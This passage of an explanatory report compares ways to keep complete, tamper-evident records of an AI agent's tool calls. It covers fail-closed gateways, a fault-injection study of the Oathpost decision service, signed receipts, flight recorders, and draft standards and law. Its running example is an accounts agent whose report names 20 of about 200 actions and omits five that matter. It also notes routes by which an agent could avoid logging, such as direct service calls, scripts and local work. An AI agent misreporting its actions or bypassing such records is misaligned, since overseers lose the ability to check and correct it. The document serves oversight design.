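| Period | From the end of the last report to 18:00, by the time of the event on the gateway's clock |
| Records and writers | Agent's log (harness); gateway's log (IT department); services' logs (each service) |
| Summarised as counts | 150 searches and look-ups, counted by a program; the report still names any that opened a sensitive folder |
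| Not covered | Files on the agent's own machine, number unknown, because no log records them |
| Decision rule | The report is incomplete if any log shows a change, deletion or message by the agent that the report doesn't name |

Under this declaration, the report would have to name 45 actions instead of 20, including the five that matter. Leaving one out would clearly break the decision rule, whatever heading the agent gave its report.

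## Systems that record an action before it runs

The decision rule in that declaration can catch only actions that a log recorded. A firm can, at least in principle, prevent unrecorded actions by sending everything the agent does through one point that saves a record of each action before allowing it. If that point can't save the record, it blocks the action. Engineers call this failing closed, and it gives the strongest guarantee of completeness currently available.

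### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee depends on three conditions:

1. The agent has no route to its tools that avoids the recording point.
2. Before the action starts, the record is on storage that survives a crash.
3. The recording point refuses an action whenever it can't write the record.

If all of these conditions hold, every action that ran has a record. Some recorded actions may never have run, because the harness can crash between getting permission and acting. The number of entries therefore gives the manager a maximum for the number of actions, as long as each entry permits only one action, whereas an ordinary log with genuine entries gives her a minimum.

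The accounts firm's gateway logged only 150 of the shift's 200 actions. Ten of the missing actions reached the gateway, which would have recorded them if it had saved each record before forwarding the call. The other 40 took routes that avoid the gateway, so no change to its logging would capture them. The manager should therefore deal with those routes first. She could have the gateway hold the passwords for the mail server, the shared drive and the accounting system, and give the agent none of them. Any call that bypassed the gateway would then fail at login.

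The gateway also has to itemise batch scripts or refuse them. Anything the agent does on its own machine is outside the guarantee altogether.

### How one system records a decision

The system that Shaw tested, Oathpost, approves or denies agents' tool calls. When the accounts agent asks to change a supplier's bank details, its software sends a request to a decision service, which works through seven steps:

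1. It checks that its policy engine has the current version of the firm's rules.
2. It reads running counts, such as how often the agent has repeated this call.
3. It identifies the call's target and looks up the tool in a register.
4. It applies the rules with two separate programs, which have to agree.
5. It checks permissions, human approvals, budgets and any emergency stop.
6. It adds the decision to a hash chain in a database and waits until the database has saved it to disk.
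7. It builds the answer and sends it.

The service has no answer to send until step 6 is finished. If a step fails, the service normally replies that it is unavailable and gives no decision.

A client library, which is code wrapped around the agent's tools, controls whether a call runs. If the agent's role is set to fail closed, the library blocks any call that hasn't been approved. If the role is set to fail open, the library runs the call when no answer arrives and saves a note of this, called a gap marker, on the agent's machine. Oathpost fails open by default, so a firm that doesn't change that setting has no guarantee that every action is recorded before it runs.

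Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

- **Answer recorded:** if a client received a decision, the chain has exactly one record of it, with the same outcome.
- **Single record:** no request has more than one decision record.
- **No phantom record:** every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent.
- **Chain intact:** the entry numbers have no gaps and every hash is correct.
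- **Fail mode honoured:** a fail-closed role runs a call only after a recorded approval, and a fail-open role leaves a decision record or a gap marker for every call that ran.

### Thirteen kinds of fault

Shaw tested the system with 13 kinds of fault, running each five times, and added five runs without a fault, for a total of 70. The faults included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing its network connection, filling its storage, and killing the decision service itself. Each run lasted 75 seconds, with 30 requests a second. The faults usually began at 20 seconds and ended at 40. A checker outside the system then compared the chain with every request and the answer the client had received.

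The table shows some of the faults, with five runs in each row except the last.

| Fault | Decision received | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Decision received after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Network cut, then restored | 8,517 | 2,573 | 49 | 45 | 177 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
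| Storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision service killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Store of running counts killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was recorded in a chain. No request had more than one record, every record matched a request, and all 70 chains passed verification. As the storage filled up, the service kept making decisions for a few seconds until it had used the last 512 KB. It then refused every request until Shaw freed some space.

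Shaw's control, in which the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, showed that the checker can detect losses. It caught the seven lost decisions that the hash chains didn't reveal. Clients had received these decisions between 2 milliseconds before the command to kill the database and 75 milliseconds after it. Losses occurred in all five runs with this setting and in none of the five with the safer one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 252. Writing the record before answering is therefore not enough if the record hasn't yet been saved to disk.

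The control tested only whether the checker notices missing records. Shaw ran no similar control for duplicate or phantom records, and built both the system and the checker, so someone else should repeat the study.

The checker can't detect whether a tool ran, so the fifth property needed a separate test. Shaw sent 17,810 calls through the client library and, in some runs, killed the database, the decision service or the store of running counts. No call in a fail-closed role ran without a recorded approval, and the library blocked 364 calls. Every call in a fail-open role ran, and 103 left only a gap marker.

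These results are strong evidence that the software keeps its records through ordinary faults. They are weaker evidence about a determined agent, because the library runs on the agent's side. An agent that can execute its own code might call a service directly if it has the password. Shaw assumes that every call goes through the decision service. Oathpost can also work through a gateway, which would be harder to avoid, but Shaw didn't test that version. The tests also didn't include a power cut or a dishonest operator.

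### Approvals for calls that never ran

Besides the 287 recorded decisions that never reached the client, 4,548 arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the client library would already have timed out. In a fail-closed role, the library would have blocked all of these calls. The service also recorded one request as approved but reported it to the client as refused. The client had sent that request 43 milliseconds after Shaw gave the command to kill the database. The database saved the record, but the connection broke before it could confirm the save.

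Together these make up 4,836 of 125,400 recorded decisions, or just under 4%. The share should be far smaller in normal use, since the runs without a fault had none.

No design can remove the problem entirely, because a crash can always come after the service saves a record and before the client learns of it. Shaw suggests that clients send their deadline with each request, so the service can refuse expired ones. Shaw also suggests linking each gap marker to the decision that the client gave up waiting for. In one set of runs, 65 calls had both a decision record and a gap marker, so a reviewer who added the two lists would have counted those calls twice. Shaw hasn't tested either remedy.

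The manager can settle many of these cases by checking the logs of the services that received the calls. Suppose the gateway meets all three conditions and recorded 203 approved calls during a shift, and the services' logs show that 197 of them ran. The true number of actions is then between 197 and 203, and she knows which six to investigate.

### The cost of waiting for the record

At low load, saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds that the service spent on a decision, or 45%. Each customer has one chain, and the service can add only one record to it at a time. This limited a single customer to a median of 58.5 decisions a second over five repetitions (range 19.4 to 63.9), with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. At full load, four customers with separate chains completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so other machines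 will give different figures.

Giving up durable storage would save little time. Each record occupies the chain for about 13 milliseconds, of which about 2.5 are spent waiting for the disk. Without durable storage, the rate rose only to 59.6 decisions a second, an increase well within the variation between repetitions.

Recording is much slower with a distant database. Adding a record takes four exchanges with the database before the final save. If each exchange takes an extra 100 milliseconds, the record occupies the chain for at least 0.4 seconds, which limits the customer to 2.5 decisions a second; Shaw measured 1.09 decisions a second.

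At 28 milliseconds per decision, recording would add less than six seconds to the accounts agent's 200-action shift. The main drawback for the firm would be lost work, because the agent has to stop whenever the recorder does. Tracekit, another system that Shaw describes, lets a firm choose the fail mode separately for each class of tool. The manager could allow inbox searches to continue during an outage but block changes, deletions, messages and anything in the payroll folder, so that any unrecorded actions would be routine.

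### Receipts from the receiving service

A receipt from the accounting system can confirm that the system changed the bank details, which an approval can't do. In Sello, Figuera's proposed protocol, the agent presents a signed token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the call. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log. The owner finds her agent's receipts by searching the log for the token's fingerprint.

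A valid receipt proves that someone with the service's signing key recorded the call, and that nobody has altered the record since. The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt without that key. The record may still be inaccurate, because the service could issue a false receipt. The receipt contains only fingerprints of the call's details unless the service adds more. The manager might learn that the agent made a successful call at 14:12, but still need a copy of the request to find out which supplier it concerned.

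If a search returns ten receipts out of 20, all ten will pass every check. Figuera identifies three possible causes of such a gap: the log's operator leaves some out, the search index doesn't include them, or the owner searches the wrong log. The paper offers three remedies:

- The log signs a statement that its answer includes every matching receipt up to a given log size.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it herself.
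- Services publish each receipt in several independent logs, and the owner searches them all.

Downloading the log is the safest of these because it doesn't rely on the operator's search results, but it takes a lot of resources for a large public log. All three remedies help only with receipts that reached a log. Figuera suggests that, to save time, a service answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background. If the service crashed before submitting the receipt, it could lose the receipt of an action that had already run, much as Shaw's control lost decisions. And if the agent works only on its own machine, or calls a service that doesn't issue receipts, there are no receipts to find.

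Services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The computation required is not the obstacle, since creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and the signed envelope is 467 bytes. For now, the manager will have to rely on the services' ordinary logs.

### Recorders that do not aim for completeness

Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, is designed for disputes over what a record contains. For each action, it stores what the model proposed, which rules the framework checked, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the documents the agent had used, the versions of its software, and any other agent that delegated the task. It periodically publishes a fingerprint of its records on a public blockchain, so two firms in a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whose copy to trust.

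The recorder adds a median of only 48 microseconds per event, and publishing a fingerprint for every 100 events costs only $2.30 per 100,000 events. Saving a record in Oathpost took over 250 times as long, although the two timings come from different machines and the systems do different work. In tests, the full version of the recorder detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people.

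However, these tests cover only events that the recorder received, because it isn't designed to ensure a complete record. It also can't guarantee that entries written after an intruder takes over the machine are reliable.

The two approaches could work well together, because frequently publishing fingerprints outside the firm would leave Oathpost's operator less time to delete the newest records. A firm that can afford only one should choose based on the risk that worries it most. If that risk is unreported actions, a plain list from a gateway that the agent can't avoid would help the manager more than a detailed, sealed record of whatever the harness passed on.

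### What standards and the law ask for

Most current proposals for recording agents' actions are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so its presence there does not imply endorsement. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on the subject, and the IETF declined on 6 July. In November, Shaw described AUDIT as an exploratory session that had not become a working group.

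SCITT, a general framework for registering signed statements in a log that outsiders can check, is further along, having become RFC 9943 in June 2026. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts it to agents, with one signed record per action. The August draft lists what such a record doesn't establish, including whether its inputs were complete, whether a named person approved the action beforehand, and whether anything happened in the physical world. Another draft, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, would have an independent custodian run the log and would require an unbroken sequence of records for registration. This would expose a lost record, but not an action that was never given a sequence number. That draft was due to expire in October 2026.

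Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, come closer to what the accounts manager needs. In their September draft, the user, the agent and the outside service each write their own records with shared identifiers, so a reviewer could match the agent's account of an email with the mail server's record. They also allow each agent to run its own store of records, but acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent.

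Some drafts call for a record before the action. The March version of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) set out a hash-chained log format. According to Shaw, the November revision requires a record before any high-risk action runs and adds signed statements of completeness. The advance record is the valuable part, since a log's own writer can sign a false statement of completeness. In *Decision Records* (2026), the component that authorises actions signs a record of each decision to allow or deny a call. By contrast, another draft recommends that tools that only observe an agent generally fail open, so that actions can still run when the tool fails.

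The European Union's AI Act requires less. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date in Sharif's March draft, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July, moved them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but one that matches invoices probably isn't.

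The quoted wording requires a system to be capable of logging but not to stop when logging fails, so a system that loses log entries in an outage might still comply. Firms that want more specific requirements can also look at ISO/IEC 24970, which deals with logging by AI systems. Whatever the law turns out to require, the accounts firm has its own reasons to insist on a record before any change of bank details.

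### The guarantees compared

| Design | What it guarantees | Whom one must trust | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, hash-chained log written by the harness | Nobody without the signing key has altered the entries | The harness and whoever runs it | Any action the harness didn't log; the newest entries |
| Agent Flight Recorder, with fingerprints on a public blockchain | Entries covered by a published fingerprint are unaltered, and deleting them leaves evidence | The harness, to report every action; the blockchain, to stay available | Any action that didn't reach the recorder; entries since the last fingerprint |
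| Receipts signed by receiving services | The agent and its operator can't forge or alter a receipt | The services, the register of their keys, and the public log | Receipts that a service never issued or the search didn't return; work on the agent's own machine |
| Record before action, failing open | Every call through the client library that ran has a decision record or a gap marker | The client library, the decision service and the agent's machine, which stores the markers | Calls that avoid the library; markers lost with the agent's machine |
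| Record before action, failing closed, at a gateway with the only passwords | Every action on the connected services has a record from before it ran | Whoever runs the gateway, its database and the network | Operations inside a script that the gateway doesn't itemise; work on the agent's own machine; records the operator deletes before a checkpoint |
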